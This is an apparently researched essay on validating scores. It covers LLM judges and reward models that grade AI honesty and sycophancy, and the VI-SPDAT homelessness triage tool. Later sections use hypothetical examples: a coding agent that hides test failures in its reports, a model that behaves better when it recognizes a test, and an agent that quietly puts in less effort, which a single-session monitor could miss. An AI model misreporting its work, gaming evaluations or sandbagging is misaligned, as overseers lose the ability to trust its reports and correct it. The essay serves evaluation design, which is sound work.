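LLM judges are usually compared with human graders. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an LLM rated 10,022 conversations for signs of sycophancy, and four research assistants answered the same questions about a random subset. The LLM agreed with a person 79.0 percent of the time on whether the chatbot had raised a particular consideration, while two people agreed with each other 72.9 percent of the time. The LLM's flattery ratings also correlated with the research assistants' ratings.

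Agreement between the judge and people is useful evidence, but both can make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and estimated how attracted the daters were. ChatGPT's ratings had correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the human ratings, but both had correlations of only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters had read negative words as rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction.

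A measure obtained in a different way is less likely to share the judge's mistakes, but it has to be a good measure itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses, and the two did not match well. Asking a model how honest it is would therefore be a poor check on its honesty score. For the coding agent, the test log is a much better check.

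### A judge that always gives the same verdict

Suppose an LLM judge passes every closing message it receives. Its verdicts don't change when it grades a message twice, or when the message's length, formatting or word order changes. If human graders pass 90 of 100 messages and fail the other ten for dishonesty, the judge agrees with them 90 percent of the time but catches none of the dishonest messages.

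*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that surveyed rubrics) uses two numbers to detect a judge that passes everything. Invariance, S, is the share of surface edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of edits to the construct after which the verdict changes. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0.

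A high S says nothing about R, because the two numbers come from different edits. A high R is also meaningless alone, since a judge that reversed its verdict after any edit at all would have R = 1 and S = 0. Averaging them doesn't help. Both of these useless judges would average 0.5, and so would one that tossed a coin. A better rough summary is the difference between the two rates of change:

R − (1 − S)

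This measure is 0 for all three useless judges and 1 for a perfect one. It doesn't show whether a flawed judge changes its score when the behavior hasn't changed or misses real changes in behavior, so an evaluator should publish both numbers.

### Small edits to scientific claims

Some tests of sensitivity are easy to pass. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate two chatbots, one set up to be more sycophantic, and the ratings distinguished them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), LLM judges scored responses written at five levels of sycophancy, and the scores rose with the level. A measure of sycophancy needs to pass tests like these, but a judge could do so by noticing any of the many ways an openly fawning response differs from a neutral one, including tone and vocabulary.

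Chen and colleagues used much smaller edits. They studied overclaiming, which is when a scientific statement goes further than its evidence. In the invented statement "The drug may reduce pain in adults after surgery," changing "adults" to "patients of all ages" widens the scope, while deleting "may" makes the claim stronger without changing its scope. Surface edits changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the level of formality.

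The researchers built and used the pairs in four steps:

1. One language model wrote an edited version of each sentence, changing one thing and keeping the length within 10 percent.
2. A model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. About 24 percent of the pairs failed these automatic checks.
3. Three people independently labeled the remaining 478 pairs. They saw the evidence and both sentences in random order, without knowing which was the original. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, and quoted the words responsible.
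4. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts by applying a cut-off. They chose each judge's cut-off so that its invariance was at least 0.90, which made the sensitivities comparable.

The third step matters most because if a model were used to determine which edits should change the verdict, the experiment would measure only whether two models agreed. In an earlier version, the checking model could reject pairs, and it rejected all 12 edits that made a claim stronger. Each time, its output identified the change but labeled it unimportant. Any judge tested on the remaining pairs would have looked better than it was.

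The three annotators agreed on 85 percent of labels on average. Their majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the construct, but only 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone. Most of the edits they did not confirm were of two kinds that added words. Some padding, such as "as is well known", made a claim of its own. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, one annotator thought describing a thing more precisely changed what the sentence claimed. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit, so the invariance figures don't measure the effect of length, one of the best-known biases of LLM judges.

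| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5 percent of surface edits and 31.9 percent of edits that changed the behavior. They were responding to the construct, but they missed about two thirds of the behavior changes. Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest invariance to surface edits and had the lowest sensitivity to behavior changes, so anyone choosing a judge for its stability could have picked the least sensitive one.

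All seven judges noticed wider scope more often than greater strength, on average 38 percent of the time versus 26 percent. They caught only 21 percent of deleted hedges such as "may". Deleted hedges may be easy to miss because the remaining sentence is fluent and contains no suspicious word. The coding agent's missing admission could be hard to notice for the same reason.

The low sensitivity is partly a result of the method. A judge may give the stronger claim a worse grade without crossing the cut-off, and Chen and colleagues count that as no change. The judges are also small or inexpensive models, so 0.319 is a poor estimate of the best current models' sensitivity. The study covered four domains, but the researchers report only combined results. The construct was overclaiming in science in all four, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at noticing an invented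 test result.

### What public test sets can detect

Judges agree closely with public test sets even though they miss so much. Chen and colleagues suspected that a judge could often match the labels without understanding the answers. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Each classifier was given two responses to the same prompt and predicted which one was labeled better.

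| Test set | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

On RewardBench, a test for reward models, a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7 percent of the time, while guessing would get 50 percent. RewardBench limited the length of preferred responses to keep length from revealing which response was preferred, but this made the preferred response usually the shorter one. RM-Bench did best because it presents each response in several styles, so style reveals little about which one is preferred.

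The term "surface features" slightly understates what the classifiers could use, since strings of three to five characters can include whole words. The classifiers also learned from labels in the same dataset they were tested on, an advantage an ordinary judge doesn't have. Still, 67 percent is a better baseline for MT-Bench than 50 percent. Matching 70 percent of the labels is very weak evidence that a judge uses more than surface features, but a judge that matches 85 percent probably does.

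### Reversed answers and reversed criteria

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's marks from the text of each criterion, without the responses. They used the medical criteria in HealthBench and a smaller set of criteria for research questions. The classifiers beat chance on both sets, and some of their scores were above 0.8 even after the researchers corrected for unequal numbers of passes and failures.

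A classifier could predict the judge's marks from a criterion's text alone even if every mark were correct, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers about chest pain will advise seeing a doctor, and few will give the exact dose of a second-choice drug. A better test would check whether the text predicts physicians' marks on the same responses equally well. If it predicted the judge's marks much better, the judge would probably be relying on what answers usually contain.

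Bagaria and colleagues added two experiments to address the problem of difficulty. In the first, a model wrote two responses to the same HealthBench conversation, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. In the second, the response stayed the same and a model reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict 16.8 percent of the time for responses by Gemma and 32.2 percent for responses by Llama.

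The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and an even older small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the pairs. The researchers checked the pairs only informally. If Mistral often failed to write a response that violated the criterion, the judge was right not to change its verdict in those cases. If only 60 percent of the pairs were sound, for example, and all the judge's reversals were among them, its sensitivity would be 0.377/0.60, or 63 percent. The experiment therefore can't show how often this judge was wrong, and it provides almost no evidence about frontier judges. The design is worth repeating with a strong judge and pairs that people have checked.

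*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. The researchers edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each one violated a safety rubric, and people corrected 14 of the edited transcripts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When the transcripts were instead edited to comply with the rubric, Opus judged 15 of 16 correctly and Gemini 12. With so few transcripts, the differences between these judges could easily be chance, but all four did far better than Qwen. Judges did worse on short answers to questions about national security risks, giving the expected verdict on only 30 to 70 percent of ten reversed answers, though a small model had written those.

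Chen and colleagues believed that nobody had measured judges' sensitivity together with their invariance, but the idea of damaging answers on purpose is older. Dev and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which Doddapaneni and colleagues did this and found that judges often missed the damage.

### Right marks for the wrong reasons

Pita's thought experiment suggests what to edit. A boy and his robot find an inscription in a cave about three people who walked a deep path and died there. The robot calls it a warning because it mentions death. The boy has learned that a warning turns readers away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead close. This inscription tells readers to follow, so he calls it a consecration. If most inscriptions about death were warnings, the robot would usually be right, and its agreement with the boy would hide that it never checked whether an inscription turned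 readers away or kept the dead close.

Pita's remedy is to divide the construct into yes-or-no questions taken from the theory behind it. Some questions test for the construct, and others distinguish it from similar constructs. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer. A published formula then combines the answers, using weights that researchers fit to human judgments. If a question that is essential to the theory gets a weight near zero, the model is probably using a shortcut.

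For sycophancy, a detecting question would be "Does the response agree with the user?" A distinguishing question would be "Is the user wrong?", because agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophantic. A judge that checks only for agreement will often be right if most users in the test are mistaken.

The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. The method also has two weak points. A model can choose its quotation after deciding on an answer, and weights fitted to human judgments will reproduce any shortcut the people took. A developer can test for both by editing only the fact the distinguishing question is about, for example by making the user right, and checking whether the verdict changes.

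### Building twenty pairs

A developer can test a behavior rubric with ten saved responses and about a day's work. The example here is the coding agent's honesty rubric.

1. Choose ten closing messages from different tasks, with the test logs that show what really happened. Five should be honest and five should hide or misstate something. If every edit made a message worse, a judge could pass by distrusting anything that looked edited.

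2. Make one small change to the honesty of each message. Honest messages become dishonest, and dishonest ones become honest. When deleting a sentence, put a neutral one of similar length in its place. In two or three cases, change the log and leave the message alone, so that "all tests pass" becomes false without a change in its wording.

3. Make one surface change to each original message. This produces the other ten pairs.

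| Changes the honesty | Changes only the surface |
|---|---|
| Replace "two tests fail" with a remark about code style | Put the same sentence in a bulleted list |
| Change "I did not run the integration tests" to "I ran the integration tests" | Write "did not" as "didn't" throughout |
| Add a missing admission that a test was skipped | Rewrite the message in a more formal tone |
| Change the log so that a reported pass is a failure | Rename a file in both the log and the message |

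4. Ask three people who did not write the edits to compare the versions. They see each pair in random order with its logs, say which version is more honest or whether the two are equal, and point to the words that decided it. Replace any pair on which they disagree or give an unexpected answer. Moving an admission to the last line, for example, may look like a surface edit to the writer and like burying bad news to a reader.

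5. Give the judge each version in a separate call, with exactly the rubric, prompt and settings it will use later. Grade every version three times and take the majority verdict. Ten originals and twenty edited versions make 90 calls.

6. Count how many of the ten honesty edits changed the verdict in the right direction, and how many of the ten surface edits left it alone. For a numerical score, decide in advance how large a change should be. Under the rubric in the first section, removing the admission from Response A should lower its score from 0.8 to 0.4.

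The same pairs can test a reward model. Its rewards are comparable only within a prompt, and most of these pairs keep the prompt the same. If the log is part of the prompt, though, editing the log changes the prompt. The developer can then score the same two messages with each log, one that is honest given the original log and one that is honest given the edited log, and check that the honest message gets the higher reward each time.

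Ten edits of each kind are enough to identify a bad judge. A judge with a true sensitivity of 32 percent, the average in Chen and colleagues' study, would get seven or more right less than 2 percent of the time, while a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent would do so about 99 percent of the time. Ten edits are too few to distinguish a good judge from a very good one, because a judge with a sensitivity of 80 percent has a 38 percent chance of getting nine or ten right. A developer who needs to make that distinction will need a few hundred pairs.

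The judge's individual errors are often more useful than the number of errors. If the judge catches false statements but misses omissions, the developer can add a criterion that tells the judge to list the failures in the log and check the message for each one. The developer should then test the new rubric on new pairs, since the change may have fixed only the errors on the old ones.

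## Test whether the score predicts later outcomes

To learn whether an agent with a high honesty score will report its failures to users next month, a developer has to compare the score with independent records of what happens later. Housing researchers usually search service records for people who return to a shelter, enter a hospital, go to jail or die. The editing test can't replace this comparison because it only checks whether the judge can spot a hidden failure in a message it reads.

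### How to measure prediction

Suppose five people took the VI-SPDAT. The two who later returned to a shelter had scored 9 and 6, and the three who didn't had scored 7, 5 and 4. Pairing each person who returned with each person who didn't gives six pairs. The person who returned had the higher score in five of them, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. An AUC of 1 means that everyone who returned scored higher than everyone who didn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

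The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tool that doubled everybody's predicted risk would keep the same AUC, so researchers also check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among people with a predicted risk of 30 percent, about 30 in 100 should have the outcome. The VI-SPDAT gives points rather than risks, so researchers must assign a risk to each score before they can check its calibration. Some AI scores already work as predicted risks. If an agent hides failures in 2 percent of test sessions, readers will naturally expect it to do so in about 2 percent of real ones.

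Two other statistics compare risks. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If one group has a risk of 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), an odds ratio of 2 means the other group has a risk of 33 percent (odds of 1 to 2). A hazard ratio compares how fast the event happens among people who have not had it yet. It suits housing records because it can include people whom researchers followed for only part of the study. If the hazard ratio were 1.2 per VI-SPDAT point, a person scoring 8 would return at 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times the rate of a person scoring 4.

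### Why housing people spoils the test

All of these statistics can mislead when a community acts on the score. In a hypothetical city, 100 people score high and 100 score low. The city houses 80 of the high scorers and none of the low scorers.

| Group | People | Return to homelessness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers with housing | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| High scorers without housing | 20 | 12 | 60% |
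| All high scorers | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Low scorers, all without housing | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Without housing, high scorers return twice as often as low scorers. But the city used the score to decide whom to house, and the housing worked, so high scorers overall return less often than low scorers and the AUC is 0.43, worse than guessing. If the city had housed nobody and all 100 high scorers had returned at the 60 percent rate, the AUC would have been 0.65.

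Medical researchers have the same problem with scores that guide treatment. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) used simulated patients to compare ways to correct for it. They found that dropping treated people gives the right answer only when treatment was random. In the invented city, dropping them leaves 20 high scorers and 100 low scorers and gives an AUC of 0.59, which is still too low because most of the high-risk people are missing from the data.

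They recommend inverse probability weighting for other cases. The researcher estimates each person's chance of treatment, drops those who were treated, and weights everyone else by 1/(1 − chance). High scorers in the city had an 80 percent chance of housing, so each of the 20 who missed out gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. Those 20 then represent all 100 high scorers, and the AUC returns to 0.65.

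The weighting fails if some people are certain to get treatment, because no similar untreated people can represent them. It also fails if treatment depended on an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. Both problems are likely in housing. A city might house everyone who scores 14 or more. And if the 20 high scorers were not housed because outreach workers could not find them, their 60 percent return rate probably overstates the risk for the other 80.

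*Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of heart disease studies, explains that a new score built from such records will underestimate the risk people face without treatment.

### The conflicting results for the VI-SPDAT

Brown and colleagues found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict who returned to homeless services in the Midwestern county they studied, although the type of housing did. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2018 analysis by Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, also found no significant prediction.

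The Midwestern result is weaker evidence against the tool than it first appears. Homeless Hub explains that the analysis covered people who had moved into permanent housing after taking the VI-SPDAT, so it can't show how often high scorers would have returned without that housing. Returns tended to rise with the score, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant, which can happen in a small sample even when a relationship is real.

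Petry and colleagues used records from 16 communities on a much larger sample of 11,036 adults who had left homelessness after living outdoors or in vehicles. They counted who returned to homeless services within a year. The odds ratios in the table are for a one-point increase in VI-SPDAT score, adjusted for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year.

| Where people went | People | Returned, scores 4–7 | Returned, scores 8 and up | Odds ratio |
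|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent supportive housing | 7,534 | 24.1% | 28.9% | 1.29 |
| Rapid re-housing | 2,701 | 14.7% | 56.2% | 2.59 |
| Family | 214 | 18.3% | 48.5% | 1.53 |
| Housing they found themselves | 587 | 15.6% | 58.0% | 1.91 |
| Everyone | 11,036 | 15.1% | 32.9% | 1.19 |

Returns rose with the score in every type of housing. The odds ratio for everyone together is lower than the ratio for any of the four groups, probably for the same reason as in the invented city. Most high scorers went to permanent supportive housing, where people return less often than others with the same score, so combining the groups hides part of the relationship.

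The results are good evidence that scores are related to returns, but they don't show that the score is accurate, because even a weak relationship will be statistically significant in a sample of 11,036 people. The published counts imply an AUC of only about 0.56 for everyone together when the sample is split at a score of 8.

The return rate also jumps between scores of 7 and 8. Among people who found their own housing, 15.4 percent of those who scored 7 returned, compared with 51.4 percent of those who scored 8. Among people in rapid re-housing, the rate rose from 14.4 to 48.8 percent. A one-point difference in vulnerability is unlikely to triple the risk of return, especially on a questionnaire with so much measurement error. People qualify for permanent supportive housing at a score of 8, so some who qualified but were housed another way may have come back for it, which would count as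 a return. Caseworkers may also have raised the scores of clients they expected to struggle.

The records themselves show signs of problems. Answers about developmental disabilities matched answers about being forced or tricked into things 96.4 percent of the time. Few people said yes to either question, so chance alone would produce about 83 percent agreement. But kappa, which corrects for chance, is still almost 0.8, even though the two questions cover different subjects. OrgCode supplied the data from communities that agreed to share it.

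Petry and colleagues say their study is not a formal test of validity. They left out 4,096 people still waiting for housing, 880 in jail or prison and 868 who had died. The score is meant to rank the risk that people still waiting face without housing, and a vulnerability score ought to predict jail and death.

The Utah study shows how much housing can distort such a test. Rehn reports that the median time before returning to shelter was 28 days for people without a housing voucher, 841 days for people in rapid re-housing, and 1,522 days for people in permanent supportive housing. The risk of return was 65 percent lower in rapid re-housing (hazard ratio 0.35) and 72 percent lower in permanent supportive housing (0.28). These figures compare people who did and didn't get housing, so they measure the programs and not the score. Part of the difference may also come from who got the vouchers.

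A "return" can also mean different things in different studies. Allegheny County (2020) found that about 85 percent of people who asked for help and got neither kind of housing did not contact its intake line, enter a shelter or meet an outreach worker in the following 12 months. That is hard to reconcile with Utah's median return of 28 days unless the two studies counted different people or different events. Some people in Utah may never have left shelter, and the 85 percent must include people who moved away or slept outside unnoticed. Before comparing two predictive studies, a reader should check who could count as returning and where the researchers looked for them.

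### Tools built to predict outcomes

The Los Angeles researchers compared the VI-SPDAT with tools they fitted to adverse events in county records. They set aside 24,398 assessments at the start of the project and used them only for the final test.

| Tool | AUC for adverse events within two years |
|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.54 |
| Revised 19-question tool | 0.60 |
| VI-SPDAT questions, weighted only for accuracy | 0.64 |
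| Statistical model with about 100 items, including county records | 0.83 |

The researchers gave up some accuracy in the revised tool to reduce racial gaps, so a different weighting of the same questions could be more accurate. But even the best weighting improved accuracy much less than adding the county's own records did. Of the people the revised tool ranked in the riskiest tenth, 57 percent had an adverse event, compared with 49 percent of those the VI-SPDAT ranked there.

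The USC Center for AI in Society also accounted for the effect of housing. For each person who received it, the researchers estimated what would have happened without housing from the records of similar people in the same area who hadn't received it. They then repeated the test assuming that housing had no effect, and again assuming that it had a large one. The VI-SPDAT's AUC stayed at 0.54 each time. So in Los Angeles, at least, the tool's success at getting people housed doesn't seem to explain its poor predictions. The estimates assume that the county's data include everything that affects both who gets housing and what happens afterward, which nobody can verify.

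In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which predicts risk from records of jail, courts, health care, child welfare and homeless services. People with too little history in the county answer a short survey made from VI-SPDAT questions. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county uses the higher of a person's two scores.

The 2020 version of the Allegheny Housing Assessment combined predictions of three outcomes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that added a fourth outcome, homelessness. It also describes a retest of the version in use at the time.

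| Outcome within 12 months | VI-SPDAT, 2020 test | New tool, 2020 test | New tool before update, 2026 report | New tool after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Frequent emergency room visits | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | | | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The 2020 comparison favors the new tool because it, unlike the VI-SPDAT, was fitted to these three outcomes. To check whether housing had hidden the VI-SPDAT's accuracy, Allegheny County also left out people who got housing, and the graphs still showed little relationship between score and outcome. This is the weaker of the remedies that Pajouheshnia and colleagues tested, but the result agrees with the one from Los Angeles.

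The new tool's accuracy for psychiatric stays and emergency visits was much lower in the later report. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the county revised the tool in November 2020 and the later data cover more years. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that an AUC measured at a tool's launch will hold.

For the update, the county trained the tool only on people it had not assigned to housing and used inverse probability weighting to make up for those it left out. It then tested the updated tool on people who asked for help between March and May 2025. Within two weeks, 19.0 percent of those with the top score of 10 were in a shelter or in contact with street outreach, compared with 8.3 percent of everyone assessed. A test on new people is more convincing than one on old records, although two weeks is a short follow-up.

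### What jail and hospital records leave out

For about five years, Allegheny County ranked people for housing with a tool that predicted who would be homeless in the next year barely better than chance (0.54 in the table). In 2020, the tool's builders had considered homelessness as an outcome, but their predictions of it from the available records were less accurate, so they chose harms that the records captured better.

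Adding homelessness to the outcomes changed who ranked highest. It now counts for half of the score, and each of the other outcomes counts for a sixth. Among people with scores of 8 to 10, the share who became homeless within a year rose from 41 to 56 percent, while the share who died hardly changed. Among single adults with the top score, the share who were women fell from 30 to 23 percent, because men were more likely to be homeless a year later. Neither version is simply correct, because the choice between them depended on what the county wanted to prevent.

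The separate predictions also show that these harms are only loosely related. The model that best predicts homelessness has an AUC of 0.71 for that outcome, but only 0.55 for psychiatric stays and frequent emergency visits.

Service records are imperfect evidence of harm. Allegheny County points out that a sick person with no transport may go to the emergency room less often than a healthier person who lives nearby. The records also had no good measure of domestic violence, so the county handles it through separate questions and reserved beds.

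The county used deaths to check whether the outcomes it predicted reflected real harm. People in the top tenth for predicted emergency visits died at 2.55 times the rate of everyone else. The ratio was 1.82 for predicted jail bookings and 1.53 for predicted contact with substance use services, with a 95 percent interval from 0.85 to 2.78 for the latter. The county dropped the substance use outcome, partly because getting treatment can be a good sign. The Los Angeles researchers did count a substance use diagnosis as an adverse event.

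In the Los Angeles algorithm, a recent night in police custody predicts adverse events well partly because a jail booking is itself counted as an adverse event. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, its residents will have more past custody and more future bookings, which will make the tool look accurate. The algorithm first gave the custody question 14 points. The researchers cut this to 5 to bring it closer to the other questions, and the AUC stayed above 0.60.

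Allegheny County argues that the risk of homelessness is a good guide to who would benefit from housing, because housing nearly eliminates that risk. If housing cut everyone's risk of homelessness by two thirds, a person with a 60 percent risk would gain 40 percentage points and a person with a 30 percent risk would gain 20, so ranking by risk would also rank by benefit. The argument is weaker for jail or hospital stays, which housing may do less to prevent. The county has also built a model to predict, when people enter a shelter, who will stay for a long time. More than 40 percent of those it flags as highest-risk go on to extended homelessness, while most shelter residents leave on their own within weeks.

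### Do reward-model benchmarks predict better models?

Developers test reward models on benchmarks of responses with known labels. The score is the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the right response first. Developers want to predict the quality of the model they will train with that reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this relationship with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, on which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers later use to grade the trained model. A reward model that had already seen those prompts could do well on both the benchmark and the later tests, and the benchmark would seem to predict quality. This resembles past custody predicting future jail bookings. To avoid this problem, Malik and colleagues took about 70 percent of their prompts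 from unpublished conversations with users and checked for overlap with 20 common tests.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. It predicted the results of training less reliably. The trained model could turn out much worse if its reward model came from a different model family, so choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good result.

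The difference makes sense, because picking the best of several responses is almost the same task as the benchmark. During training, the reward model has to grade responses from a model that keeps changing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark's responses may be misleading if the model being trained writes very different ones.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two were nearly tied on three benchmarks.

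| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices with unsound reasons | 20–40% | 37–62% |

The researchers then used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B to train separate copies of the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

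Lai and colleagues attribute the problem to reward models preferring the right reply for unsound reasons. For example, when a user is upset, a reward model may prefer the kind reply because it has bullet points. The reward model gets the benchmark question right, but a model trained with it will learn to write bullet points. The table's last row gives the range across the three benchmarks.

Comparing one pair of reward models is enough to show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results, but not to show how well accuracy predicts quality in general. The collapse may also have happened because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model it trained, which is the condition that Malik and colleagues found important.

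Deliberately changing the reasons gives better evidence. The researchers trained one set of reward models only to choose correctly and another set to choose correctly for sound reasons. At the smaller of two sizes, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each benchmark, but on HelpSteer3 the share of correct choices with unsound reasons was 44.6 percent for the first set and 34.6 percent for the second. Models trained with the second kind of reward model were consistently better. However, the measure of soundness has a weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Unsurprisingly, it had the best score of all the models tested.

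### From test scores to conduct after release

A behavior rubric's scores should predict what the model does with real users. The coding agent's developer could plan a study before release to test whether they do.

The developer would first finalize the rubric, the judge and the test tasks, and record a predicted rate of hidden failures for each model and type of task. After release, the developer would randomly sample real sessions from users who had consented, and use test logs and later bug reports to identify failures the agent had not reported. The developer could not rely on the same LLM judge for both the score and the outcome, because a judge that overlooks omissions in tests will overlook them in real sessions too.

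The sample has to be fairly large. If the true rate is 2 percent, estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 sessions per model. The number of models also matters, because a worthless rubric would rank three models correctly by luck one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six models.

Test tasks often differ from real work. Suppose an agent hides failures in 1 percent of short tasks and 10 percent of long ones. If 80 percent of test tasks are short, it hides failures in 2.8 percent of the test. If 70 percent of real tasks are long, it hides failures in 7.3 percent of real work, even though it behaves the same way on tasks of the same length. The developer can correct for this by weighting the test results to match real use, or can build the test from real sessions.

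Rare behavior is harder to predict. An agent that never hides a failure in 500 test sessions could still hide one in up to about 0.6 percent of real sessions, or 6,000 in a million.

Acting on the score can make this test misleading too. Suppose five versions of the agent hide failures in 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 percent of test sessions, and the developer releases only the best three. The rubric may distinguish a 1 percent version from a 15 percent version very well, but the three released versions are so similar that their scores may hardly predict which does best with users. Extra monitoring of the riskiest of the three would further hide the relationship between scores and outcomes, just as giving housing to high scorers does for triage indices.

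AI developers can run the rejected versions on copies of real tasks, in an isolated environment where the agent's actions don't affect users. They can also record what each version wrote before any monitor stepped in. Both methods let them observe what happens without the intervention, which housing researchers can only estimate.

### When a model recognizes the test

A homeless person usually knows that the VI-SPDAT is an assessment, but a language model may or may not recognize a test. If the model behaves better when it recognizes one, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

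The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes tests. Suppose Model A hides 1 percent of its failures in sessions it classifies as tests and 8 percent in other sessions. It classifies 90 percent of tests and 5 percent of real sessions as tests. Model B hides 4 percent of its failures in both tests and real sessions.

| | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 8% = 1.7% | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 8% = 7.65% |
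| Model B | 4% | 4% |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order. Adding more test sessions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. This could happen even with a perfect judge, because the messages it graded really were honest.

A developer can use matched tasks to reveal the problem, giving the model the same coding task in one setting that looks like a test and another that looks like ordinary work, then comparing how often it hides a failure. The two versions should be equally difficult, so that they differ only in what the model has reason to believe about its situation. The developer can use the same design to check other suspicions, such as that an agent works less hard for some purposes than for others. A monitor that reads one session at a time could easily miss this reduced effort, since a poor result in a single session looks like an ordinary mistake.

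Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is useful, but it can't replace comparing the model's behavior on matched tasks. A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the question itself may make it suspect one. If the developer finds no difference on matched tasks, that may be because the model recognized both versions as tests. Using copies of real sessions reduces this risk, but the final check is still to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior after release.

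## Test whether the score means the same for every group

A score can predict outcomes fairly well overall and still be inaccurate for one group. Suppose Black clients with a VI-SPDAT score of 7 return to shelters as often as White clients with a score of 9. A community that houses people in order of score will house those White clients first, even though the Black clients' risk is just as high. An LLM judge can do similar harm if it gives lower marks to good answers written in a minority dialect.

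A gap in average scores, which people who suspect bias usually check first, can reflect a real difference in the groups' circumstances. For example, if healthy Black tenants become homeless because landlords turn them away, an accurate count of health problems could be lower on average for homeless Black people than for homeless White people. Equal averages don't prove fairness, because they would be wrong if one group really had more problems.

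Two other comparisons are more informative because each holds something constant. Differential item functioning occurs when groups at the same level on the construct answer an item differently, or a grader scores them differently on it. Differential prediction occurs when groups with the same score have different outcomes.

| Comparison | What it holds equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
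| Average scores | Nothing | White clients have a higher average |
| Differential item functioning | Level on the construct | Equally ill clients answer a question about medication differently |
| Differential prediction | The score | Clients with a score of 7 return to shelters at different rates |

### Comparing people at the same level

On one VI-SPDAT question, people get a point if they don't take medication a doctor told them to take. Wilkey and colleagues object that the question assumes access to medical care. Someone who never sees a doctor has no prescription, so if two people are equally ill, the one with less access to care is less likely to get the point.

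Researchers can't observe vulnerability directly, so they usually match people on their total score for the other items. Suppose that among people with the same total, 60 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B say yes to the medication question. The odds of a yes are 1.5 in Group A (0.6/0.4) and 0.67 in Group B (0.4/0.6), so the odds ratio is 2.25. Test publishers commonly treat anything above about 1.9 as a large difference. But with only 50 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 1.0 to 5.0, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 with 500 in each.

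In a real study, people have many different totals. The researcher can calculate an odds ratio at each total and combine them, or fit a logistic regression:

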